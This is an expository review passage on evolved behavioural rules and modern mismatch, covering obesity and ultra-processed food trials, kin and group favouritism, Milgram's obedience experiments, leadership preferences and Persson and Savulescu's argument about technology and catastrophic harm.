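People in richer populations used more energy in total because their bodies were larger. Adjusted for body size, age and sex, energy use fell by about 6% from the least to the most economically developed population. Most of that fall was in energy used at rest, and energy spent on activity did not change significantly. The Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, used about as much energy for their size as Americans and Norwegians. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012), in *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, had earlier measured the Hadza to test the common belief that foragers burn more calories than Westerners.

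Men in the most developed populations had a body fat percentage 12.5 points higher than Hadza men. The largest differences in adjusted energy use between economic groups were associated with a difference of only about one point. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that lower energy use explains at most about a tenth of the rise in obesity that comes with economic development. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure*, a review of the method, reaches a similar conclusion because the energy people spent on activity did not decline while obesity rates rose. The disposition to rest seems to contribute little to obesity, though it may still do harm because exercise protects health in other ways.

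The remaining explanation is that people eat more, or absorb more of what they eat. McGrosky and colleagues inferred this, rather than measuring it directly, from the fact that people at a steady weight must take in as much energy as they use. But a heavy person has to eat more than a light one just to stay the same weight, whatever made that person heavy. So the study gives good evidence against inactivity as the main cause, but much weaker evidence about what makes people eat more. Because it compares populations at one time, it also can't show that development caused the difference.

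In the 25 populations with dietary data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet, even after adjustment for economic development. Meat consumption was not associated with body fat once the analysis included ultra-processed food. People in richer populations were also taller and had more lean tissue, which accounted for much of their higher BMI. The food supply that makes many people fat has therefore also helped people grow.

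### Two trials of ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from cheap extracts of other foods, together with additives. They include most sweets, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) tested whether such foods make people eat more. Ten men and ten women lived for four weeks in a research ward of the US National Institutes of Health, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Meals on the two diets had similar amounts of sugar, fat, fibre and salt per calorie. The researchers gave participants about twice as much food as they needed to keep their weight steady and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

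| | Ultra-processed diet | Unprocessed diet |
|---|---|---|
| Food offered per day | 5,435 kcal | 5,436 kcal |
| Energy density, leaving out drinks | 2.1 kcal per gram | 1.2 kcal per gram |
| Share of calories from protein | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Food eaten per day | about 3,000 kcal | about 2,500 kcal |
| Average weight change in two weeks | gained 0.9 kg | lost 0.9 kg |

On average, people ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. The gap was still 459 kcal in the second week of each diet, so it was not just a reaction to new food.

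On the unprocessed diet, participants lost weight even though they had twice as much food as they needed, free and without effort. Even on the ultra-processed diet, they left more than two fifths of the food, so they were not following the rule "eat whatever is available". The insurance hypothesis can't explain the different results on the two diets, since participants could count on their next meal equally in both.

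Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, and their ratings of hunger and fullness were similar too. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* treats this as evidence against the common view that people overeat these foods because they are unnaturally tasty and not very filling. Hall and colleagues did not design the trial to find the cause, but they discuss several possibilities:

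- Apart from the drinks, the ultra-processed food had nearly twice as many calories per gram. The researchers had matched the energy density of the meals as a whole by dissolving fibre in drinks, which do little to make people feel full.
- People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute. Softer food is easier to chew and swallow, so they may have eaten more before they began to feel full.
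- People may eat until they have had enough protein. They ate almost exactly the same amount of it on both diets. A person who gets 390 kcal of protein from 2,500 kcal of the unprocessed diet would need about 2,790 kcal of the ultra-processed one to get as much. This would explain roughly half the gap, which is the most that Hall and colleagues think protein could account for.

One result from the trial makes it less clear that processing itself caused the difference in intake. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use, and on those days they ate meals not served on other days. They ate almost the same amount on both diets on chamber days, about 2,650 and 2,630 kcal. The effect may therefore depend on which processed foods people eat, or on where they eat them.

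The trial isolates the effect of the food's form, because supply, cost and effort were the same throughout. It can't show which foods people would choose, because participants couldn't switch between the diets. In a shop, the rule of getting the most calories for the effort would favour the ultra-processed diet. Hall and colleagues estimated that ingredients for a week of meals at 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 for the ultra-processed diet and $151 for the unprocessed one, so a dollar bought about 40% more calories on the ultra-processed diet. Ultra-processed meals also take less work to prepare.

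Dicken and colleagues ran a longer trial, called UPDATE, with 55 hospital staff in England who were overweight or obese. Participants lived at home and ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed one for eight weeks each, in random order, with a four-week break in between. The researchers delivered about 4,000 kcal of food a day and again let people decide how much to eat. This time both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating advice, so the ultra-processed one consisted of products such as ready meals and cereals with better nutritional profiles than usual.

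People lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, a difference of about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.87). Processing therefore seemed to matter even when the diet was otherwise healthy, but a plentiful supply of ultra-processed food did not make people gain weight. Before the trial, the participants got about two thirds of their calories from such food. The ultra-processed diet mainly improved their nutrition, which Dicken and colleagues think probably explains the weight loss. They caution that someone who normally eats little ultra-processed food might not get the same result.

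Unlike the people in Hall's trial, these participants rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour. Ten people dropped out during that diet and two more in the break after it, but nobody dropped out during the ultra-processed diet. Part of the difference in weight loss may therefore have come from people enjoying the minimally processed food less. People lost more weight on the minimally processed diet, but their LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease, fell further on the ultra-processed one.

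Other trials are few, small and short. Those covered by *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review, had about 10 to 55 participants each and lasted from two days to eight weeks. Adults usually become obese over years, and *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* (2026) warns against assuming that the effects of a short trial would continue for that long. Someone who gained 0.9 kg every two weeks would gain more than 23 kg in a year, which very few people do. In Hall's trial, intake on the ultra-processed diet was already falling by about 25 kcal each day.

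### A stopping rule that can be misled

The trials suggest that people have a stopping rule and that some foods delay it. Appetite hormones are part of the mechanism. In Hall's trial, levels of PYY, a hormone that reduces appetite, were higher on the unprocessed diet, and drugs that imitate another gut hormone make people eat less. Two later analyses of the same trial also suggest that people have some ability to regulate what they eat. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* argues that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, and *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* attributes part of the lower intake on the unprocessed diet to "human nutritional intelligence".

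During a meal, the body cannot directly measure how many calories it will absorb. It relies on proxies such as the bulk of the food, the time spent chewing and perhaps the amount of protein. These were probably good guides when most food was bulky and needed a lot of chewing, but soft, dense food supplies more calories before the same signals build up. This fits the general argument about misfiring rules, but the rule that misfires is the one that ends a meal. The popular story about ancestors who ate all they could find therefore blames the wrong rule.

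Some critics of the food industry say that companies engineer products to overcome people's restraint. The trials support part of this claim, since the form of the food changed how much people ate when the supply was the same. But they contain no evidence about what the companies intended. Companies may use soft textures and low water content because these make food cheap, convenient and slow to spoil. John and colleagues' theory of proxy failure implies that companies trying to sell more food could arrive at recipes that delay fullness without anyone intending that effect.

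These explanations are compatible, because a product can only defeat a stopping rule that relies on something the product can change, but they suggest different remedies. If abundance alone were the problem, people should overeat any appetising food that was free and plentiful, and in Hall's trial they didn't. If the form of the food is the problem, manufacturers could reduce overeating by changing it. The weight loss on UPDATE's healthier ultra-processed diet is some evidence for this, though people lost more on the minimally processed one. Hall and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which the two diets would match in protein content and in energy density (excluding drinks), and the ultra-processed diet would include foods that people eat slowly. If people still ate 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, bulk, eating speed and protein would not explain the difference, and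 the case for some other effect of processing would be much stronger.

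## What does the evidence on loyalty to kin, groups and leaders show?

Unlike overeating, which mostly harms the person who does it, favouring a relative, a group or a leader may benefit the person who does it while harming strangers. A rule of loyalty can therefore cause great damage while still serving the function it evolved for. There is good evidence that people nearly everywhere favour their kin and, less strongly, their groups. The evidence for an evolved rule of obeying leaders is much weaker.

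### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection would favour helping a relative even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result. Suppose a gene variant inclines people to help their brothers. A carrier's brother has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the same variant from the same parent, so on average half of what brothers gain goes to other carriers. The variant spreads if that half is greater than what the helpers lose. For relatives in general, the condition is rb > c, where b is the relative's gain and c is the helper's loss, both measured in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

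A favour that benefits a brother by 10 and leaves the giver worse off by 2 meets the condition, because half of 10 is 5, which is more than 2. The same favour to a cousin doesn't, because an eighth of 10 is only 1.25.

Now suppose that the giver is an official, the favour is a building contract, and the brother's bad work causes strangers a loss of 1,000. The strangers' relatedness to the official is zero, so their loss is multiplied by zero and the favour still meets the condition, as it would if they lost a million. The office greatly increases the favour's effect on other people, but this doesn't change whether the favour meets the condition.

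A forager who did this much harm would have been in more danger than the official. The official's net gain is only 3 units, so a one-in-ten risk of losing 40 units to the victims' retaliation would outweigh it. Relatedness might also have protected the victims. If they lost 1,000 units between them and their average relatedness to the giver was above 0.003, which is less than that of third cousins, the harm to his inclusive fitness would exceed his gain. Biologists measure relatedness against the population average, so the victims would have to be more closely related to him than the people they compete with. But Kim Hill and colleagues reported in 2011 that most members of a typical band in 32 foraging societies were not close relatives. Fear of retaliation therefore probably restrained favouritism more than kinship with the victims did. Taxpayers who each lose a little, and don't know why,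 are much less likely to retaliate.

### Favours at a third person's expense

Nobody can see relatedness, so selection could only produce dispositions that respond to signs of it. In 2007, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found two of these signs. The first was seeing one's mother care for a sibling as a baby, which older siblings had usually done. Younger siblings could not have seen this, and for them the sign was the number of years the two had lived together as children, which predicted how many favours they did for the older sibling and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. The same signs predicted disgust at the thought of incest, as the case of the kibbutz children would suggest.

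People also accept more pain for closer kin. In a 2007 study, Elainie Madsen and colleagues asked participants in Britain and South Africa to hold a painful sitting position against a wall, and paid a named relative more the longer the participant held it. Participants generally held the position longer for closer relatives.

Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and Kimbrough (2016), in *Kinship, Fractionalization and Corruption*, used a bribery game to study what people will do to strangers for a relative's sake, which the earlier results don't show. One player can offer a bribe to a second, who plays an official. The official can refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing in return, or keep it and make an effort that benefits the briber and harms a third player, who has no say.

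No court will enforce a bribe, so the briber has to trust the official. Suppose the bribe is 5, the official's effort costs him 3 and the favour is worth 12 to the briber. An official who cares only about himself keeps the 5 and does nothing, so nobody should bribe him. But if the briber is his brother, and he values his brother's gain half as much as his own, the favour is worth 6 to him. That is more than his effort costs, so he does the favour and his brother can safely pay. Kinship thus provides trust where a lack of it would otherwise discourage bribery. Muthukrishna, who studies the evolution of culture, similarly describes bribery as a cooperative act between two people.

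In the experiment, 849 students in Canada and Iran played the game with strangers and with either siblings or members of their own ethnic group. The researchers varied which two of the three players were connected. Students in both countries showed favouritism, but favouritism among non-kin was stronger in Iran. *An experimental study of kin and ethnic favoritism* (2020) reports that siblings favoured each other in all three countries it covers, while favouritism towards friends and members of the same ethnic group varied. Researchers who ran a modified version of the game in 2025 again found that people's willingness to bribe and to harm the third player depended substantially on which players were related.

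The sibling result fits Hamilton's rule, and the replication makes it more credible. However, the sums at stake were small, and players knew researchers were watching. Siblings may also help each other because they will meet again at home, a reason that does not depend on shared genes.

### Kinship institutions and nepotism

Societies differ greatly in what they expect people to do for relatives. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, 2019) scored populations on five customs that bind relatives closely: cousin marriage, polygamy, extended families under one roof, descent through one parent's line, and clans or villages whose members live close together or marry one another. Most of their records describe life around 1900, before industry had much effect on these populations. They compared the scores with modern measures of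 trust and favouritism.

Countries with more intensive kinship did worse on most of the measures. Their United Nations diplomats left more parking tickets unpaid in New York, where immunity let them ignore the fines. Their people also trusted strangers less relative to family and neighbours. In countries with more cousin marriage, business leaders reported that relatives held more of the senior executive jobs, although the five-custom score predicted this only weakly.

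Countries differ in many other ways, so comparisons within a country are more informative. Italian provinces where cousin marriage was twice as common collected about eight fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of about 28. This difference held when Schulz and colleagues adjusted for schooling and for the old border between the northern and southern kingdoms. People in provinces with more cousin marriage also used fewer cheques, which require some trust in banks and strangers. Fewer than 30% of people used them in the provinces with the most cousin marriage, compared with more than 60% in those with almost none.

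They also studied people born in Europe to immigrant parents. An increase of one standard deviation in the kinship score of the mother's country was associated with a change of 8 to 12% of a standard deviation in trust, fairness, conformity and individualism. These effects are small, but one would expect the customs of the mother's country to matter less to people who grew up among European institutions.

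Schulz and colleagues think that the medieval Western Church weakened European kin groups by banning cousin marriage, and so made Europeans more trusting of strangers. They admit that there is no decisive historical experiment to prove it. Le Bris and Gay (2023) reanalysed Schulz and colleagues' data in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits* and found that distance from early centres of farming, such as the Fertile Crescent, predicted kinship intensity better than exposure to the Church did. They argue that small families were already normal in western Europe before the Church acted. But they accept that kinship and psychology are associated, and mainly dispute where the differences in kinship came from.

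A more damaging objection is that something else may explain both. Persuasion's *The WEIRDest People in the World*, a critical review of a book by Schulz's co-author Joseph Henrich, attributes about 18% of the differences in trust to kinship. Almost a third of the countries in that sample had once been communist, and the reviewer thinks communism made people distrust one another. Communism can't explain differences between Italian provinces, since none of them had a communist regime. Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and Kimbrough (2019), in the published version of their paper, found a similar association between in-marriage and corruption, across and within countries. They used historical differences in marriage customs to separate cause from effect, and concluded only that the relationship "could be causal".

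Even if the association is causal, it gives only indirect support for an evolved rule. The disposition to favour siblings seems to exist everywhere, so it can't explain why some countries have much more nepotism than others. The studies compare institutions, and their results suggest that institutions largely determine how far people extend favouritism beyond their closest kin. The studies don't measure technology. Countries with the most powerful technology tend to report less nepotism, whereas we would expect more if power simply made people more partial to their families. An act of nepotism may still do more harm in a powerful state than in a weak one, but the studies don't measure the harm per act.

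Weak kinship also has costs. In *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), Jonathan Beauchamp, another co-author of the Church study, denies that looser family institutions are better, noting that close families provide a financial safety net. People also disagree about whether some partiality to kin is a moral duty.

### When a relative gains office

The economist J. F. Riaño compared the careers of Colombian civil servants before and after a relative became a top official, which helps show the effect of a family member gaining power. His data, described in VoxDev's *Bureaucratic nepotism* (2023), cover the careers and family ties of more than 1.1 million civil servants across the whole public sector from 2011 to 2017. After a relative's appointment, workers were 40% more likely to be promoted and earned 2 to 5% more.

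Riaño compared workers who won promotion with those their managers passed over. Promoted workers usually had more education and experience and fewer records of misconduct, but among relatives of top officials these advantages disappeared or reversed. This is evidence against the idea that favouritism does little harm because families know which of their members are good at the job.

This is the best available evidence on the official's favour, because the relatives were there all along and only the power of one of them changed. Hamilton's rule alone doesn't explain why the benefits went mainly to relatives three to five degrees apart, such as nieces, cousins and cousins' children, since under that rule siblings and children should come first. Riaño attributes this pattern to auditors not checking these more distant ties. Officials seem to have helped the relatives they could help safely,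 which again suggests that the risk of punishment matters as much as relatedness.

Nepotism may also have less to do with the favour-giver's own feelings than Hamilton's rule suggests. *Kinship pressure and firm-worker matching* (2025), an International Growth Centre report on experiments in Zambia, found that business owners hired outsiders more often when they had a socially acceptable excuse. Relatives tended to perform worse. Some owners evidently hired family because relatives pressed them to, and would have preferred someone else. The relatives who pressed them may have been following an evolved rule, but that may also be true of anyone who wants a job.

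### Loyalty to groups

In experiments published in 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tested how little it takes to make people favour a group. They showed paintings by Klee and Kandinsky to schoolboys in Bristol, then told each boy privately whether he was in the group that preferred Klee or the group that preferred Kandinsky, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between other boys whom he knew only by group and number. He could not give points to himself.

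Most boys gave more to their own group. In some choices, a boy could give his own group more points only by reducing its lead over the other group. In one, he could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to an outsider, or 7 and 1, or a pair in between such as 13 each. Many boys gave their own group fewer points to keep it ahead, though fairness also influenced their choices.

The experiment shows that loyalty to a group doesn't require kinship, a shared history or a threat. However, the boys had no information to base their choices on except the groups, so they may have assumed they ought to use it. They may also have expected their own group to favour them in return. David Karp and colleagues tested the second possibility in 1993 by paying some participants a fixed sum, so their pay didn't depend on anyone else's choices. Among them, the bias largely disappeared. If people favour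 their group because they expect favours in return, the underlying rule is closer to "cooperate with people who are likely to cooperate with you", and people use group membership to judge who is likely to do so.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the experiments on cooperation within and between groups. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group. This means that a random person dealing with a member of their own group would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The difference was larger when people's payoffs depended on one another, which fits the explanation from reciprocity. It came mainly from extra cooperation within the group, since people treated outsiders much as they treated strangers whose group they didn't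 know.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) found in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* that people generally cooperated more with their compatriots than with foreigners, so the bias is not limited to Western students. Nations are far larger than any group our ancestors lived in, so a disposition that selection shaped in small groups seems to extend easily to millions of strangers. This has benefits, because a country where people cooperate only with those they know can't easily raise taxes or an army.

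Parochial altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. The experimental evidence is much stronger for the altruism than for the hostility. In *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) found that people were more inclined to trust and help their own group than to harm the other, and that people concerned about their reputation cooperated more with both groups.

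In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm a rival group. Members of small groups could keep their money, pay into a fund that helped their own group, or pay into another fund that helped their group just as much but also took money from a rival group. Most of what people gave went to the harmless fund. In an earlier type of experiment that offered only the harmful fund, people gave to it. Some behaviour that looks like hatred of outsiders may therefore come from wanting to help insiders and having no harmless way to do so.

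### Could war have produced parochial altruism?

Altruists give something up to help others, and parochial people miss chances to trade with outsiders, so evolution seems likely to favor selfishness over either trait. In *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles used a computer simulation to test whether altruism and parochialism could have evolved together.

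Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, describe a simulation of 20 groups of 26 agents. Each agent is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial or tolerant of outsiders. All agents start out selfish and tolerant. When two groups meet, the probability of a peaceful encounter is the share of tolerant agents in one group multiplied by the share in the other. A hostile encounter becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do the fighting.

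For example, suppose parochial altruists make up 80% of one group and 20% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. An encounter between the two groups is hostile with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. A hostile encounter leads to war with probability 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the groups go to war about half the time they meet. The stronger group wins 80% of such wars, and the rest are draws. Some of the parochial altruists on each side die, but the winners' descendants replace some of the losers.

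Under these conditions, the two traits could succeed only in combination. A commentary that Bownds (2007) reproduces on his blog describes two stable outcomes, in which populations came to consist mostly of peaceful, selfish traders or mostly of generous warriors. War in only 10 to 20% of encounters was enough to keep the warriors dominant.

The simulation shows that war could have selected for parochial altruism, which many biologists had doubted, but not that it did. The result depends on how often ancient groups fought, which is disputed. Bowles estimated in 2009 that war caused about 14% of deaths in a sample of prehistoric and recent foraging populations. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings among 21 mobile foraging peoples in 2013 and found that most arose from causes such as personal quarrels, family disputes and accidents. The model also rules out war between groups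 with equal shares of fighters, although well-matched countries have fought many of the worst wars.

Even if the simulation is right about the past, it doesn't show whether parochial altruism now produces worse results. In the model, wars select for fighters because the winners gain more than they lose. Weapons of mass destruction could make the winners lose more than they gain, but the experiments on cooperation don't test this and mostly involve small sums of money.

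### Milgram's experiments on obedience

In 1961 and 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a memory study. An experimenter in a lab coat asked each one to give a man in the next room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, and to make it 15 volts stronger each time. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used four standard prompts, which began with a request to continue and ended with the claim that the volunteer had no other choice. In the first version of the experiment, 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

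Milgram ran many other versions, and obedience varied enormously between them.

| Version of the experiment | Share who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives instructions by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other "volunteers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Volunteers choose the level themselves | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 0% |

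No ethics board would now approve the full procedure, so Jerry Burger repeated only part of it, in a study published in 2009. He stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to leave, because 79% of Milgram's volunteers who went past that point in the comparable version had gone on to the end. In Burger's study 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, against 82.5% in Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported a similar procedure in Poland in 2017, in which 72 of 80 people went as far as the equivalent switch. Thomas Blass compared full replications from several countries and found average obedience of about 61% in the United States and 66% elsewhere. So the behaviour isn't limited to Americans or to Milgram's time, but the recent studies stopped too early to show how many people would continue to the end today.

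Milgram thought that people who enter a hierarchy stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. He suspected that this capacity evolved because organised groups did better than disorganised ones. This is the simplest form of the "stand by your leaders" rule, but it is hard to reconcile with his own results. An experimenter has the same authority by telephone as in the room, yet far fewer participants obeyed when the orders came by telephone.

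Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher propose a different explanation, which they call engaged followership. They think Milgram's volunteers kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of the science. With Joanne Smith, they asked people to read descriptions of different versions of Milgram's experiment and judge how far each would lead a volunteer to identify with the experimenter or with the victim. Obedience had been higher in the versions that readers thought encouraged identification with the experimenter.

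The standard prompts provide a further test, because only the fourth is plainly an order. None of the people in Burger's study who heard it went on, but the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted three times, which weakens this evidence. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore ran an online study in 2014 in which each participant received only one kind of prompt. Participants had to choose insulting words for increasingly sympathetic groups of people. They went on longest when the prompt appealed to the needs of the experiment, and gave up soonest when told they had no choice.

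Choosing an insulting word is very different from giving someone electric shocks, so the online study can't settle what happened in Milgram's experiments at Yale. Gina Perry and colleagues examined Milgram's archive and reported in 2020 that volunteers who fully believed the victim was in pain were more likely to stop. Some of the volunteers who obeyed had probably guessed that the shocks were fake, which complicates every interpretation of the experiments.

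If Haslam and Reicher are right, much apparent obedience is loyalty to a group or a cause, and people don't need a separate rule for leaders. The most relevant result for technology is that volunteers were less willing to hurt a man in the same room than one behind a wall. The sight and sound of suffering seem to act as cues to stop violence, and machines that let people do harm from far away remove those cues.

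### What people want in a leader

The psychologist Mark van Vugt applies the idea of mismatch to how people choose leaders. In his account, human ancestors knew their leaders personally and followed them only in particular tasks, such as a hunt or a raid. Physical strength was useful in a leader who might have to fight or break up fights. A modern president or company director seldom does either, but van Vugt thinks voters and employees still prefer people who look strong.

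There is some evidence that voters prefer taller leaders. Gert Stulp and colleagues found in 2013 that taller candidates for the American presidency received more of the popular vote. But they were not significantly more likely to win, and the number of elections is small.

People also seem to want more dominant leaders when they feel threatened. Hemant Kakkar and Niro Sivanathan reported in 2017 that support for dominant leaders was greater where the economy was less secure, both in American data and in surveys from 69 countries. In 2025 Lasse Laustsen, van Vugt and many colleagues published an experiment with about 5,000 people in 25 countries. Participants who imagined their country in conflict with another preferred a more dominant leader than those who imagined peace. A result from so many countries is good evidence that the response is widespread.

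People's preference for dominant leaders when their group is threatened is much weaker evidence of mismatch. Evidence of mismatch would have to show that such leaders served threatened groups well in the past and serve them badly now, but these studies measured only what people preferred. A forceful leader may still be useful to a country in conflict, for instance in bargaining with a forceful opponent. People who choose one may also have learned from history or films what a wartime leader is supposed to be like.

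Foraging peoples supply the strongest evidence against a simple inherited rule of obedience. In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed reports on 48 small-scale societies and described how their members criticised, ridiculed, disobeyed and moved away from men who tried to dominate them, and in extreme cases killed them. The !Kung of the Kalahari, whom Richard Lee studied, would insult the meat that a successful hunter brought home so that he wouldn't think of himself as a chief. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers together dominated anyone who might otherwise have dominated them.

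These practices would have been unnecessary if nobody had wanted to rule. Boehm concluded that humans inherited tendencies to dominate, to resent being dominated and, to some extent, to submit. Selection could have favoured following useful leaders and resisting overbearing ones, rather than standing by leaders unconditionally.

His evidence comes from recent societies, which may not resemble Pleistocene ones. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that Pleistocene societies were probably more varied, and that some may have been large, settled and unequal. If so, people may have evolved to adjust to whatever hierarchy they were born into.

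The sanctions Boehm describes also worked because followers could leave with their families and find food elsewhere, and because anyone with a spear could kill a sleeping bully. A ruler with guards, prisons and a guarded border is much safer from his subjects, even if they resent him as much as foragers would. It may not take much technology to weaken this check. Peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast had neither farming nor states, but they caught large numbers of salmon and dried them for the winter. People who left would have lost their share of the fishing sites and stored food, and these societies had hereditary chiefs, nobles and slaves.

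## When does a misfiring rule become a catastrophe?

The chiefs of the Pacific Northwest could enslave their neighbours, but they couldn't harm anyone on another continent. Today a few governments could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, and billions of people are together changing the climate. *Unfit for the Future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) argues that human morality, which evolved in small groups, is inadequate for handling such power, and recommends research into drugs and other biomedical ways of improving people's morality.

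Their diagnosis has four steps:

1. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them.
2. Technology increases both powers, but the power to harm grows more.
3. People care most about the present and about those close to them.
4. People feel less responsible for a harm when many others help to cause it.

The first two steps could hold for any species with fragile bodies, whatever its psychology. Only the last two concern evolved rules.

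### Harming and benefiting

Anyone with a car could kill a dozen strangers today by driving into a crowd. Few drivers will ever have the chance to save a dozen lives in one day, because a dozen people would have to be in danger and the driver would have to be in a position to help. Persson and Savulescu give this example in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) and compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is taken away and stays up only if nearly all the cards remain in place.

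Persson and Savulescu were replying to the bioethicist John Harris, whose *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) had attacked an earlier version of their argument. Harris pointed out that a vaccine can permanently prevent a disease and so save as many people as the disease would have killed. They answer that the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas colonists had spread the disease with infected blankets, which required almost no medical knowledge.

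Persson and Savulescu also claim that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good, because a rescue is only one of the countless things she needs to go on living. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a benefit as making someone better off than she would otherwise have been. A swimmer who pulls a drowning girl from a river gives her all the years she goes on to live, which are the same years she would lose if someone drowned her. The car example therefore supports the claim that people can do harm more often than good, but not the claim that a killing does more harm than a rescue does good.

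The house of cards analogy also makes the world look more fragile than it is, because bodies heal and people rebuild cities. Hiroshima had regained its pre-war population by 1958.

For the second step, Persson and Savulescu (2024) say in *On the prospects of longtermism* that no technology could do as much good as weapons of mass destruction could do harm. Synthetic fertiliser is a strong counterexample, since Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it fed nearly half of humanity. But technology hasn't made it as quick and easy for a small group to do great good as to do great harm. Fertiliser's benefits depend on millions of farmers working year after year, whereas a few people could start a nuclear war in an afternoon.

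The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls technology's effect so far overwhelmingly positive. Persson and Savulescu don't deny that earlier progress was worth having. They suggest that the balance of good and harm changed around the middle of the twentieth century, when people became able to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm.

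### Which evolved limits matter?

Savulescu and Persson, in *Moral Enhancement*, think that moral feelings developed in groups of no more than about 150 people. In such a group, it was usually enough to feel guilty about injuring someone you knew. Such feelings are a poor guide to climate change because they respond to harm that a person can see and trace to a single act.

An average American emits about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly one part in 2.7 billion of the world total. Nobody could detect the effect of so small a share, but at the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of about $190 in damage per tonne, it does about $2,700 of harm. Someone who took that much from a neighbour would probably feel guilty, but few people feel guilty about driving to work.

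The victims of climate change are also distant, but some are already being harmed. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues estimated in 2021 that human-caused warming was responsible for 37% of summer heat deaths between 1991 and 2018 in the 732 places they studied. Savulescu and Persson were too optimistic when they wrote in 2012 that the damage would probably not become serious until the end of the century. If people also tolerate harm that is happening now, indifference to the distant future can't be the whole explanation. Distance in space and diluted responsibility remain plausible causes.

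Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracy will correct these biases. According to the jury theorem, a majority of many independent voters is very likely to be right if each voter is right slightly more often than not. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a bias towards the present lowers each voter's accuracy to 49%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

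The danger from weapons of mass destruction involves other limits, and between states the important ones are partiality towards one's own country and mistrust of outsiders. A government may threaten to destroy a foreign city to protect its own people, without wanting anyone to die. The philosopher William MacAskill is hopeful about the long-term future partly because he thinks people rarely do bad things for their own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but reply that people also do great harm as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake.

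A lone terrorist is a different problem, because most people's inhibitions against killing work well and the danger comes from the few who lack them. There were probably always such people, but a murderous forager could kill only a handful of others. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* similarly distinguishes threats that people designed to be destructive, such as biological weapons, from those that persist through apathy, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance.

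### The arithmetic of many actors

Persson and Savulescu expect that "perhaps millions" of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. They argue that even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wanted to cause large-scale harm, a huge population would be bound to include some of them.

Suppose each of n actors independently has a chance p of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses an invented value of 1 in 100,000 for p.

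| Actors | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The risk of at least one disaster grows at first in proportion to the number of actors, then levels off as it approaches 100%. The expected number of disasters keeps growing, and a million actors would cause ten a year on average.

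Real actors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a million of them are harmless in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year a war or panic raises each one's chance of causing a disaster to 1 in 1,000. Each actor's average chance is still 1 in 100,000 a year. But the chance of any disaster in a randomly chosen year is about 1%, instead of the nearly 100% it would be if they were independent, and about a thousand disasters happen in the bad year. Disasters could also cluster because people copy each other. Bostrom thinks the idea of destroying a city would occur to many more people once somebody had done it.

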